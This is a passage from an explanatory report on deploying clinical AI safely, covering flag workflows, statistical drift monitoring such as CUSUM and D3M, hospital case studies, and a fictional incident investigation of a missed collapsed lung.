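The burden of a flag depends on how the hospital uses the model. If a radiologist reads every scan and the model gives a second opinion, a flag only removes that opinion. If the hospital uses the model to choose which scans a radiologist reads first, or which ones nobody needs to read, each flag creates work. At five minutes a scan, reading 65 flagged scans would take about five and a half hours.

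The clinician reading a flagged scan should probably form a judgement before seeing the model's answer, if they see it at all, because clinicians tend to follow a model's advice even when it is wrong. They should also know why the system flagged the case. A misrouted scan needs a technician, a child's scan may need a paediatric radiologist, and an image with an unusual finding may need a specialist in that disease. If three out of four flags are false, staff may start to dismiss them without looking closely, so it helps to record what each clinician found and review the threshold for flagging.

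Withholding an answer can be dangerous because a nurse who sees no sepsis warning may assume that the patient's risk is low. The screen needs to show that the system has not assessed this patient, and the ward needs a fallback, such as scoring vital signs by hand. Someone also has to be available to read flagged scans at night, or an urgent case could wait longer than it would have without the model.

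### What language models offer instead

These scores are hard to apply to a language model that writes advice, because it has no fixed list of diagnoses. A hospital that can't inspect the training text also can't identify patients who resemble those in it, which it would need to do to set a threshold. The model does calculate a probability for each word it might write next, but vendors don't always make these probabilities available, and a low one may only mean that the diagnosis has several names.

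A doctor can ask the model how sure it is, but Ma and colleagues caution that the answer isn't calibrated, meaning that the model's stated confidence doesn't reliably match how often it is right. Instructing the model to decline when it is unsure has the same weakness.

Asking the model the same question several times is more informative. Software can ask it five times, group answers that mean the same thing, and refer the case if the answers disagree. Like an ensemble, this method misses errors that are repeated consistently. If a model gives the same wrong diagnosis on 98% of runs for a certain kind of patient, five runs will disagree only about 10% of the time, and the doctor will usually see five matching wrong answers. A model from another company might catch some of these errors, though language models often make the same mistakes.

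Rules about when the model can be used are cruder but don't depend on its confidence. A hospital can limit the model to certain questions and block it for groups it hasn't been tested on, such as pregnant patients or young children. The software has to get details like pregnancy and age from the patient's record, because a doctor may leave them out of the question.

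## Monitoring a system for deterioration over time

An OOD detector checks one patient at a time, so it can't show whether a system has become less accurate over the past year. To detect such a decline, staff have to track measurements across many patients, such as the share of laboratory results missing when the model runs or the share of alerts that turn out to be correct.

*High Time for Pathology AI* cites research by Vela and colleagues in which 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations got worse over time. The combinations came from several fields, and the article cautions that the figure doesn't estimate how many pathology systems will degrade. Many hospitals would not know if their own systems had degraded. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that most radiology AI systems in use lack robust performance monitoring.

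### Inputs, outputs, overrides and outcomes

A hospital can monitor a model's inputs as soon as they arrive, including patients' ages, the type of scanner used, the number of missing values and the time each value takes to reach the model. These checks can reveal a broken laboratory connection within hours. But many changes in inputs are harmless, and a model can become less accurate even when its inputs stay the same, if the relationship between those inputs and the outcome changes.

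Outputs are available just as quickly. Staff can count each day's alerts or track the average predicted risk, but both may stay the same when patients' outcomes change. The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses a model to estimate the chance that a veteran in primary care will enter hospital or die within 90 days. Several VA programmes treat the top 10% of scores as high risk, so counting high-risk patients can't reveal a problem. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, while the share of veterans who entered hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%.

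The vendor of a language model may change the model itself. A hospital can run the same test cases every week, several times each because the model's answers vary, and compare the results. This can detect a change in the model, but not a change in the patients.

Clinicians usually respond to alerts within minutes or hours. If they override more alerts, the model may have become less accurate, or they may be tired of alerts. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as notifications were repeated. Overrides can also stay low while a model gets worse, because clinicians often follow wrong advice. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months. Two of them had data on clinicians' responses to alerts, and those responses were not clearly associated with loss of calibration in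 either system.

Confirmed outcomes, or labels, are the only direct evidence of whether a prediction was right, but they take the longest to arrive. In Kopanitsa's study, the delay was typically one to three days for transfers to intensive care, three days to two weeks for sepsis, and two to eight weeks for diagnoses in specialist clinics.

### Control charts and CUSUM

All these measurements vary from day to day. A control chart, a method from industrial quality control, helps staff distinguish ordinary variation from a real change. They plot the measurement x each day and compare it with its usual mean μ and standard deviation σ:

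alarm if x is below μ − 3σ or above μ + 3σ

If the measurement follows a normal distribution and nothing has changed, about one day in 370 falls outside these limits. The chart treats each day separately, so it can take weeks to detect a small but lasting change.

The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, adds up the deviations from day to day:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − k)

A CUSUM chart raises an alarm when its running sum S exceeds a threshold h, commonly 4σ. The allowance k, often σ/2, keeps ordinary variation from accumulating, and S never drops below zero. A matching sum, which adds μ − xᵢ − k each day, detects decreases.

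Suppose that 10% of a model's inputs are usually missing, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Then k is 1 and h is 8. After a software update, the missing share rises slightly:

| Day | Missing inputs | Added to the sum | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12 − 10 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 14% | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 13% | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 11% | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 15% | 4 | 10 |

CUSUM raises an alarm on day 5. The control chart's upper limit is 16%, so it raises none.

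CUSUM with these settings detects a lasting change of one standard deviation in about 8 days on average, compared with about 44 for the control chart. It also raises more false alarms, roughly one every 168 days instead of one every 370. These figures assume that the daily values are independent and normally distributed. Hospitals are often quieter at weekends, so a hospital may need to compare Saturdays with earlier Saturdays.

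Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, applied both methods to medical images. Most of the team worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. They scored each image by how similar a neural network's internal representation of it was to the average for the training images, then averaged the scores for each day.

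Researchers simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. In one test, the model was meant to receive horizontal CT slices, but up to 1% of each day's slices ran in another direction. From day 31, this share rose to between 3% and 5%. CUSUM detected the change two days later. The control chart raised an alarm on day 37 but then returned to within its limits, so staff might have dismissed the alarm as a fluke. In a test with chest X-rays, other kinds of scan replaced 2% to 4% of the images, and CUSUM detected the change in one day.

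The comparison may understate how well a control chart can perform. According to the paper, the chart's limits came from the spread of individual training images. An average of 100 images varies only about a tenth as much as a single image, so such limits would be far too wide for daily averages.

The changes were also fairly easy to detect. In the CT test, the network had learned from labelled examples of both right and wrong slices. A network trained without those labels identified at most 1.4% of the wrong slices. When the team mixed children's chest X-rays with adults', CUSUM detected the change quickly but had already raised several false alarms. Some of the children were teenagers whose X-rays looked much like an adult's. None of these tests measured whether a diagnostic model became less accurate, so staff would still have to check that after an alarm.

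### Why outcome labels arrive late and can mislead

Labels for a model that predicts events over 90 days aren't complete until the 90 days have passed, and other labels depend on a pathologist's report or on staff coding the record. If a diagnostic model becomes less accurate on 1 January, diagnoses take eight weeks to confirm, and reviewers need four weeks of cases to see a difference, they won't find the problem until late March.

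The labels that arrive first may also be unrepresentative, because obvious cases usually get a diagnosis sooner than difficult ones. Analysts should therefore wait until nearly all the patients from a week have labels before judging the model's performance that week. Some patients never get a label. If doctors order a confirmatory test only when a model flags someone, many of the cases it misses will go unrecorded and its sensitivity will look too high. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged patients can correct for this.

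Successful treatment creates a different problem, because it can prevent the event that the model predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 patients at high risk of deteriorating, and 40 of them would do so without extra treatment. Another 20 patients will deteriorate without a flag. Doctors treat everyone who is flagged and prevent half of the 40 cases:

| | If nobody acts on the flags | If doctors treat flagged patients |
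|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40 / 100 = 40% | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 40 / 60 = 67% | 20 / 40 = 50% |

The model makes the same predictions in both columns, but it looks much worse in the second because the treatment worked. A hospital might therefore withdraw a useful system. Retraining on these outcomes could also do harm, because the new model would learn that patients like the 20 whom treatment saved are at low risk. Conversely, if staff start to ignore the alerts, more flagged patients will deteriorate and the model will appear to improve.

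Hospitals can't tell from outcomes alone whether a model has become worse or treatment has improved. Running the system in silent mode before launch gives a baseline unaffected by its alerts. After launch, clinicians can review a sample of flagged patients and judge whether they needed the treatment, though the clinicians will sometimes disagree. Withholding alerts for a random group of patients would give a cleaner comparison, but this is hard to justify if the alerts are known to help. The problem is smaller for a model that detects an existing condition, because treating a broken hip doesn't change whether the original X-ray showed a fracture.

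### D3M: monitoring without labels

Because labels are late and unreliable, *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), a method that doesn't use them after training. Like the ensembles described earlier, D3M compares slightly different versions of a model and assumes that they will disagree more about patients for whom the model is unreliable.

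During training, developers give the network a final layer that produces a range of plausible logits for each patient instead of a single set. Averaging over this range gives the model's official prediction, and random draws from it give alternative predictions.

The calibration step establishes how much disagreement is normal. Developers take a batch of m familiar patients whom they didn't use in training and draw K alternative sets of predictions. For each set, they calculate:

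disagreement rate = (patients whose alternative prediction differs from the official one) / m

They record the highest of the K rates, φ, and repeat this with many other batches to get a list of the maximum disagreement rates that occur when nothing has changed.

Once the model is in use, the software calculates φ in the same way for each batch of new patients. It raises an alarm if:

φ ≥ the (1 − α) quantile of the recorded rates

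Suppose developers calibrate D3M on 1,000 batches of 50 patients and set α to 5%. If 95% of the recorded rates are below 0.18, a new batch triggers an alarm when any alternative set of predictions differs from the official ones for at least 9 of the 50 patients. About 5% of batches will trigger an alarm even if nothing has changed, so a hospital that checks one batch a week should expect two or three false alarms a year.

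Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a model that predicts death within 14 days, using records from general internal medicine wards. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and monitored it on each later half-year. The model's performance hardly dropped, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with other methods. They then trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on batches with a growing share of patients from other age groups. Performance clearly fell, and all the methods detected this, so D3M's advantage on the hospital data was fewer false alarms. The age test was artificial, since few hospitals would train a model for all adults only on younger ones.

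D3M was less reliable on small batches. On heart-disease records from different hospitals, it detected a known drop in performance 69% of the time with batches of 50 patients (standard deviation 33 percentage points across ten runs). An older method called Detectron detected the drop 82% of the time (standard deviation 4 points), but it needs the original training data and has to retrain networks during monitoring. On microscope slides of lymph nodes, D3M detected the drop 99% of the time with batches of 50.

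Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M detects harmful shifts and resists false alarms about harmless ones, but only under certain assumptions about how the patients and the correct answers have changed. As with an ensemble, all the versions may share the same error. After training, D3M uses only the inputs, so its disagreement rate will not change if the same inputs start to imply a different risk. D3M also requires a particular final layer, so a hospital can't easily add it to a purchased system without the vendor's cooperation.

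### How much deployed and ageing models have drifted

At the VA, the problem was a change in outcomes. Kolla and colleagues recalculated the model's scores for 7.2 million veterans, using one score per person per year from 2016 to 2020, and compared them with what happened in the next 90 days. The VA started using this version only in January 2019, so the earlier scores show how it would have performed. Positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, adding an estimated 18,288 false positives in the final year. Sensitivity stayed at about 48%, and the AUROC was stable. There was no significant change before the pandemic.

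Most of the fall in positive predictive value came from the outcome becoming rarer, as in the earlier screening example. With sensitivity and specificity unchanged from 2016, the drop in the outcome rate from 3.8% to 3.0% would by itself have lowered positive predictive value to about 14.9%. Kolla and colleagues also retrained the model without the inputs that had changed most, but this didn't reduce the drift. Some veterans may have needed hospital care and stayed away during the pandemic, so fewer hospital stays don't necessarily mean better health. If the model flagged these veterans, the study would have counted them as false positives.

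The change still affected how the VA could use the scores. Several of its offices track how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care. Among the high-risk veterans who had a palliative care visit, the share of false positives rose from 61% in 2018 to 69% in 2020. The model was also poorly calibrated at the highest predicted risks, where decisions depend most on calibration.

Older studies found similar problems over longer periods. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes work by Davis and colleagues, who used VA hospital admissions from 2003 to build several kinds of model for predicting acute kidney injury that develops during a hospital stay. When they tested the models on admissions up to 2012, the AUROC stayed near 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite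 a later kidney-injury study in which drift varied and updating the model could improve its performance.

The same article gives a larger example from heart surgery, a study of 317,292 operations between 2001 and 2011. At the start of the study, a model called EuroSCORE predicted an average death rate of 5.6%, while the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, while the actual rate was 2.8%. A hospital that compared its results with these predictions could have concluded that its surgeons were exceptionally good.

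*Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) also cites Rahmani and colleagues, who documented data drift across 112,972 patient encounters. Data drift is a change in a model's inputs, so this figure alone doesn't show how much accuracy a model lost.

Kopanitsa's four systems let us compare calibration and AUROC over time in routine use. The models and their thresholds did not change during the study. The table includes the calibration slope, which is the slope of a line fitted between the predicted log odds and the log odds of the actual outcome. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

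| System | AUROC: before use, first 6 months, later | Calibration slope: before use, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: outcomes predicted from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, calibration clearly worsened in the first six months, while the AUROC fell by only 0.01. After that, when system A predicted an 80% risk for a patient, the true risk would have been about 65%, if the reported slope and intercept came from the same fitted line. Someone monitoring only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late.

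The order is less clear for system D. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, while the confidence interval for its slope still included 1. The two measures also have different scales, so a larger numerical change in the slope doesn't by itself mean that calibration deteriorated more.

In all four systems, worsening calibration was more strongly associated with missing inputs than with changes in patients' demographics. In systems A and B, the values most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. The association suggests that hospitals should monitor missing data while they wait for outcomes, but it can't establish that the missing values caused the loss of calibration. All four systems also belonged to one organization.

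### Mayo Clinic's radiology programme

Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, monitors 17 imaging algorithms that its staff developed and that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline organs or improve images, and people review their output. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring programme, which the team expanded in the spring of 2024. Before that, the team often learned of missing results from radiologists who were waiting for them.

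Software checks the algorithms every day and emails technical staff about failures or high memory use. Anyone who reviews an algorithm's output can report an error. Each week, the team examines how often each algorithm ran and how often it failed, using control charts with limits based on earlier years. The team also compares patients and scanner settings with those in the development data. A new scanner model or a value outside the previous range triggers an alert. Once a year, the team reviews each algorithm in depth and asks its users for feedback.

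The weekly run counts showed that two algorithms had stopped receiving scans. One traces nerve pathways in the brain. Its count fell to zero because someone had changed the description attached to the scans, and the routing software no longer recognized them. Staff ran the algorithm on request until they had updated the routing rules. The other outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, and it had stopped receiving scans because of changes to the hospital's computer systems. The team retired it because a suitable alternative was already in use.

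Another alarm, which had a harmless cause, came in a week when radiologists appeared to be using the body-composition algorithm far more than usual. Radiologists can accept or reject some results in a viewing program, and a new user had been clicking on this algorithm's results by mistake while trying to use a kidney-stone algorithm. The team improved its training materials.

An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing, but each case looked different and individual error reports had not revealed the cause. In the annual review, the team analysed a year of failures together and found that many came from new photon-counting CT scanners, which often produce very large images and thin slices that the algorithm could not process. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes to prepare a case without the algorithm's outline, compared with 19 minutes with it. The algorithm also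 ran for more than an hour on some scans before failing. The team stopped sending it the largest images and thinnest slices while developing a new model.

All these problems concerned whether an algorithm ran and who used it. Finding wrong output still depends mainly on people noticing and reporting it. For three algorithms, the hospital keeps the outlines that specialists have corrected, so the team can measure how much the specialists changed. For many other systems, a hospital would have to pay someone to check a sample of the output.

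### Why averages miss error clusters

Suppose the hospital in the earlier implant example has just started seeing patients with the implant, who now make up 2% of all its patients. Its classifier's overall error rate then rises from 4% to 4.9%.

If the hospital checks a random sample of all patients, it needs about 3,000 labelled cases to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the error rate hasn't changed. A hospital with 10,000 patients a year would need confirmed diagnoses for everyone it scanned in three and a half months. If staff could check only 100 cases a month, checking 3,000 would take two and a half years.

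Checking implant patients separately requires far fewer cases. Suppose staff review ten of them and raise an alarm if the classifier is wrong about three or more:

| True error rate in implant patients | Chance of at least 3 errors in 10 |
|---|---|
| 4% (no problem) | 0.6% |
| 50% (error cluster) | 94.5% |

With 200 implant patients a year, the hospital sees ten in less than three weeks.

Monitoring the inputs may not help much with implant patients. In the FDA team's simulations, CUSUM detected unfamiliar images that made up only 2% to 4% of the total, but those images weren't chest X-rays. A scan with an implant looks much more like an ordinary scan, so it would change the daily average less. D3M also calculates disagreement over a whole batch, and a batch of 50 patients would include only one implant patient on average.

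The small test works only if someone already suspects implants. A hospital can test other groups too, but each one adds a chance of a false alarm. If it tested 50 non-overlapping groups this way and the classifier had no problem with any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 27% in each round. The hospital could start with a short list, such as patients with newly introduced devices and groups the vendor knows were rare in the training data. After an alarm, staff can check another ten patients from that group before deciding there is a cluster.

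## Investigating an incident: what morbidity and mortality review offers

Monitoring can show that a system's errors have increased, but not how one wrong output led to a patient's injury. To find that out, hospitals can adapt morbidity and mortality review, which they already use for surgical complications and unexpected deaths. In these reviews, clinicians meet regularly to examine cases that went badly, learn from them and change practice.

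### From individual blame to systems

Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon, promoted an early form of this review in the 1910s. He followed up his patients, recorded why some had done badly and published the results, including his own mistakes. Morbidity and mortality meetings later became a standard part of surgical training, and the body that accredits specialist training in the United States began to require them in 1983.

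A department usually chooses deaths, serious complications and cases that would teach its doctors something for review. A doctor involved in the case presents it chronologically, and colleagues ask questions and discuss what they would do differently. Because departments choose cases by their bad outcomes, they seldom discuss the same mistakes in patients who were not harmed.

Early meetings often concentrated on who had made the mistake. Research on industrial accidents gradually changed this. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) describes the best-known result, the "Swiss cheese" model of 1990. Each slice represents a safeguard and each hole a weakness in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are "active failures" by frontline staff, such as positioning a patient wrongly for radiotherapy. Others are "latent conditions",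 such as poor training, which can lead to many different active failures, so correcting one of them may prevent more accidents than disciplining one person. *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine, brought this thinking to a wide medical audience.

Investigators apply this idea through root cause analysis. They establish a timeline, identify the active failures and then look for the latent conditions behind them. In a simple version, they ask "why?" five times, which tends to produce one chain of causes and miss the others. Wong and Pawlicki call the search for a single cause "root cause seduction", and they cite reviews in which many investigators stopped at a human error without asking what had led to it.

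The London Protocol avoids the term "root cause". Vincent, Adams and colleagues (2024) argue in the revised edition, *Systems Analysis of Clinical Incidents*, that an incident usually has many causes, which often combine in unexpected ways. Investigators first work out what happened to the patient and which parts of the care went well. They then identify "care management problems", such as a delayed prescription, and check which safeguards worked. Finally, they look for contributory factors at eight levels, from the patient's illness up to national regulation. The original framework had seven levels, and the revised edition adds one for devices, digital applications and AI.

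### Does it change practice?

There is little good evidence on whether these investigations make care safer. *Systems analysis of clinical incidents* (Vincent, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on incident analysis from 1990 to 2024 and found 20 eligible studies. Fifteen mainly described what an investigation had found, with little or no criticism of the method. Only five examined the analysis process itself, and none used an experiment or compared methods directly. The studies made many recommendations but almost never ranked them by importance.

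De Micco, Di Palma and colleagues (2025), in *From Blame to Learning*, write that morbidity and mortality rounds and root cause analyses often produce formulaic reports that nobody acts on. In their more encouraging example from Tuscany, investigators used the London Protocol to trace a cluster of prescribing errors mainly to badly designed prescribing software and poor communication at handovers. The organization redesigned the software and standardized handovers, and De Micco and colleagues report that safety measurably improved. This before-and-after account can't rule out other causes of the improvement, but it shows an investigation leading to changes in software and procedures instead of advice to be more careful.

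### A fictional missed diagnosis

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to decide which chest X-rays a radiologist reads first. One evening, a 61-year-old woman with metal rods along her spine arrives at the emergency department, breathless after a fall. She has a small collapsed lung, but the classifier gives the X-ray a low score, so it goes into the routine queue. Her condition worsens overnight, and she spends three days in intensive care before recovering.

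The first duty is to the patient. Vincent and colleagues advise that a senior clinician, ideally one she knows, should tell her what happened, apologize where appropriate and explain how the hospital will investigate, even though the causes are still unclear. Staff should ask what questions she wants answered. In this case, they should also tell her that an AI system helped decide how soon a radiologist would read her X-ray.

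The hospital then appoints a small team. The protocol calls for at least two people, one who knows the clinical area but wasn't involved in the incident and one with experience of investigations. Neither should manage any of the staff they interview. For an AI incident, the team also needs someone who can run the model and interpret its logs.

### Preserving the evidence

In an ordinary investigation, staff quickly collect records, written statements and physical items such as medication bottles. For the classifier, the equivalent evidence is:

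- the original X-ray and the cropped, resized version that reached the classifier
- the scores for every finding, including those below the threshold
- the version of the model and of the software that prepares the image
- the threshold in force that evening
- the screen exactly as the doctor saw it

The hospital has to save these before an update or routine deletion removes them. A later version of the classifier might give the same X-ray a different score, and a redesigned screen would make it hard to understand why the doctor felt reassured.

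Risk scores need even more care because a patient's record keeps growing. If investigators recalculate a sepsis score a week later, they may include a blood result that arrived after the original calculation, and the new score could look much more accurate than the one the ward received. Investigators therefore need a copy of the original input values, including which ones were missing.

Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, the log is the only reliable record of what the doctor read. It should contain the whole conversation, any hidden instructions from the vendor or hospital, any documents the software retrieved, and the model's version and settings. Investigators can then repeat the question to estimate how often the error occurs. If 14 of 20 runs miss the diagnosis, the original answer was typical of the model, while one miss in 20 would suggest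 a rarer error.

Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* that automatic technical logs may omit the clinical setting and be hard to interpret. They recommend that an incident report also cover the sequence of events, the working environment and any other systems that affected the output.

### The timeline and what the doctor saw

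The team combines the logs with the patient's record and interviews:

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 19:40 | A radiographer takes the chest X-ray | Scanner log |
| 19:42 | The classifier scores collapsed lung at 0.31, below the threshold of 0.50 | Classifier log |
| 19:55 | A junior doctor views the X-ray for 70 seconds, then writes "X-ray clear" and keeps the patient for observation | Viewer log, notes, interview |
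| 02:15 | The patient's oxygen level drops, and a second X-ray shows a large collapsed lung | Patient record |
| 02:40 | Doctors insert a chest drain | Patient record |
| 07:30 | A radiologist reads the first X-ray and reports a small collapsed lung | Radiology report |

The classifier's log shows a score of 0.31, but the doctor's screen showed a green message, "No urgent findings", instead of the number. In the interview, she explains that the rods hid part of the lung and that she took the message to mean the X-ray was normal. It meant only that the score was below the threshold. Nobody had told her that the hospital used the classifier just to set the reading order.

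An investigator who saw only the timeline might conclude that she had been careless. Vincent and colleagues warn that a decision that looks clearly wrong in retrospect may have been reasonable at the time. They also recommend watching normal work in the clinical area. An investigator who spent an evening in this department might find that most doctors treat the green message the same way.

### Would a different output have changed her care?

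The team now asks what would have happened if the classifier had flagged the X-ray. According to the hospital's logs, radiologists usually report flagged X-rays within 22 minutes, so the doctor would probably have had a report shortly after 20:00, six hours before the patient's condition worsened.

But the radiologist might also have missed the collapsed lung. Anyone who knows the outcome will find it easier to see, so the team mixes the X-ray with 19 others and gives them to five radiologists who don't know about the case. Four spot the collapsed lung. Emergency physicians then estimate a 75% chance that closer observation and a repeat X-ray would have prevented the stay in intensive care. On these figures, a correct flag would have had about a 60% chance of preventing it (0.80 × 0.75). Radiologists who know they are being tested may look harder than usual, so the true figure could be lower.

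The team should also ask what would have happened without the classifier. Before the hospital bought it, radiologists read emergency X-rays in order of arrival, with an evening wait of about three hours. They would have read this one at about 22:40. The classifier's low score moved the patient's X-ray back in the queue, so she waited longer than she would have without it. It may have shortened the wait for other patients.

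### Testing for the cause

Specialists in drug safety face a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine. As Balendran and colleagues describe, these specialists may stop the drug to see whether the symptoms go away (dechallenge) or give it again to see whether they return (rechallenge). They then grade the link as certain, probable, possible or unlikely, or record that they can't yet classify or assess it. For AI systems, Balendran and colleagues recommend reproducibility tests, which establish the conditions under which an error recurs, and ablation studies, which examine how each component contributed to the error.

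An AI system is easier to test than a drug because investigators can run it again on the same data without risk to the patient. In the fictional case, the same version scores the X-ray 0.31 again. The previous version scores it 0.33, so a recent update probably didn't cause the error. When the team removes the rods from the image, the score rises to 0.68, which would have triggered a flag.

However, the classifier might mistake the edited area for a collapsed lung. To check this, the team makes the same edit to ten X-rays of patients who have rods but no collapsed lung, and the scores hardly change. The team therefore grades the rods as the probable cause of the low score. A stronger conclusion would need more patients with both rods and a collapsed lung.

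These tests can explain only the classifier's output. Nobody can rerun the patient's night in hospital, so the link between the low score and her stay in intensive care depends on the estimates above. The team should grade the evidence for the cause of the error separately from the evidence for its effect on the patient, because it could be nearly certain why a classifier made an error but quite unsure whether the error harmed anyone.

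### Contributory factors

The team next goes through the London Protocol's eight levels:

| Level | Finding in this case |
|---|---|
| Patient | Metal rods hid part of the lung |
| Individual staff | The doctor had started in the department a week earlier and had no training on the classifier |
| Task | No guideline covered X-rays in which metal hides the lung |
| Team | No senior doctor checked the X-ray that night |
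| Working environment | The doctor was looking after 14 patients |
| Technology | The screen showed the same green message for every score below the threshold |
| Organization | The hospital had stopped reading emergency X-rays in order of arrival without checking the classifier on patients with implants |
| Institutional context | The purchasing rules did not require accuracy figures for such patients |

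Investigators looking for one root cause might stop at "the classifier missed a collapsed lung". The hospital could then ask the vendor for a better model but leave the misleading message in place. De Micco and colleagues advise investigators of an AI diagnostic error to examine the algorithm's place in the clinical pathway, the training staff received and the steps taken to make sure they questioned its results, as well as the algorithm itself.

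The list also helps the team judge which safeguards are worth adding. A second doctor could check every X-ray, but Wong and Pawlicki caution that two checks can fail for the same reason. Two doctors short of time might both rely on the same green message. If the second check catches an error, staff may not notice that the first check failed, and the first check can keep getting worse.

### The algorithmic audit and other patients

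Incident investigation starts from one patient, while an audit tests the system on many. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a way to look for failure modes. It counts even a correct output as an error if the system clearly reached it in a flawed way, because the system is likely to be wrong another time. For example, a classifier might find collapsed lungs by recognizing chest drains.

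The audit has five stages. In the first, scoping, auditors define what the system is for and how it should affect care. They then map how data pass through the system and where the system fits into clinical work, and list the ways it could fail. Next, they collect the model's documentation, earlier test results and suitable data. Then they test the system by looking for common features among its errors, comparing groups of patients and, where possible, altering inputs to provoke mistakes. Finally, they write a report with actions to reduce the risks and a plan for another audit.

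Auditors rank the risks they have listed by severity, likelihood and how easily staff would detect a failure. In a published audit of a hip-fracture classifier, the auditors scored severity and likelihood from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and a likelihood of 4 meant several times a day. They left out detection because staff could not easily have detected most of the failures. If a team multiplied the two scores, a potentially fatal error that occurred once in six months would score 4, the same as a harmless one every few hours. Liu and colleagues stress that these scores help set priorities but don't measure safety.

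*Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022) reports that the hip-fracture audit found several failure modes and a drop in sensitivity at the threshold chosen in advance. One example in Liu and colleagues is an extremely obvious fracture that the classifier missed. A human reader would probably have caught it, so auditors who tested only difficult cases might never have found this type of error.

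In the case of the woman with spinal rods, the hospital first needs to find other patients with rods whose X-rays the classifier scored as low risk. Hospitals already trace patients like this after other failures. Vincent and colleagues mention cases in which several hundred patients had to return for HIV and hepatitis tests because a clinic had reused dental equipment without sterilizing it properly. The next section explains how to find and check the patients an AI system may have affected.

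### Actions and owners

De Micco and colleagues criticize reports that end with "better communication" or "more training". They want recommendations specific enough for a hospital to budget for and check. The team might propose these:

| Action | Owner | Deadline | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send every chest X-ray that shows spinal metal straight to a radiologist | Head of radiology | Same day | Weekly count of such films and how long each waited |
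| Recheck earlier X-rays of patients with spinal metal | Radiology safety lead | Two weeks | Number rechecked and missed diagnoses found |
| Replace the green message with "Not yet read by a radiologist" | Clinical computing lead, with the vendor | Six weeks | Ask ten doctors what the new message means |
| Test any new version on saved X-rays of patients with rods | Manager responsible for the classifier | Before installation | Share of collapsed lungs found |

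Vincent and colleagues caution against basing recommendations on a single incident. Too many isolated recommendations can overwhelm a hospital, and a hastily added safeguard may cause new problems. But sending X-rays with spinal metal to a radiologist requires few resources and is easy to reverse, so the hospital can do it while it gathers more cases. Redesigning the screen or replacing the classifier needs stronger evidence that the problem is widespread.

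### Where the analogy breaks down

A morbidity and mortality meeting may change how a surgeon operates the next day, but discussion alone does not change a classifier. Unless the meeting leads to changes in the system or in how staff use it, the risk remains almost as high as before.

Doctors who were at the meeting might be more careful with such X-rays for a while, but those who were absent or join later won't know about the case. Clinicians also tend to follow wrong advice, as the experiments described earlier showed. Overriding the system can also bring extra work and risk. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who believes that a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, although an AI tool has flagged it as highly suspicious. To override the tool, the doctor must document and justify not doing a biopsy, and the patient could come to harm if the tool was right.

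One case is also weak evidence of an error cluster. In the earlier implant example, 100 of the classifier's 492 yearly errors, or 20%, occurred in patients with implants. If the classifier had been equally accurate for everyone, only 8 of 400 errors, or 2%, would have. An error in a patient with an implant is therefore ten times as likely if the cluster exists. If the hospital had thought there was a 1% chance of such a cluster, one error would raise this to only about 9%:

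odds before: 1 to 99

odds after: 10 to 99

probability after: 10 / 109 ≈ 9%

Even this is too generous if nobody had thought of implants before the incident. Almost every patient is unusual in some way. If investigators consider 100 features, each present in 2% of patients, the average patient has two of them. After an error, the investigators could blame either one, even if it was unrelated. The editing test in the fictional case provides separate evidence that the rods matter, but the team still has to check other patients.

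Hindsight can distort how investigators judge the model as well as the doctor. Once they know about the collapsed lung, they may see a score of 0.31 as a warning that the system should have passed on. But hundreds of healthy patients may have scored 0.31 that month, and a threshold low enough to flag this patient would have flagged all of them too. Before lowering the threshold, the team should count how many extra X-rays radiologists would have to read urgently.

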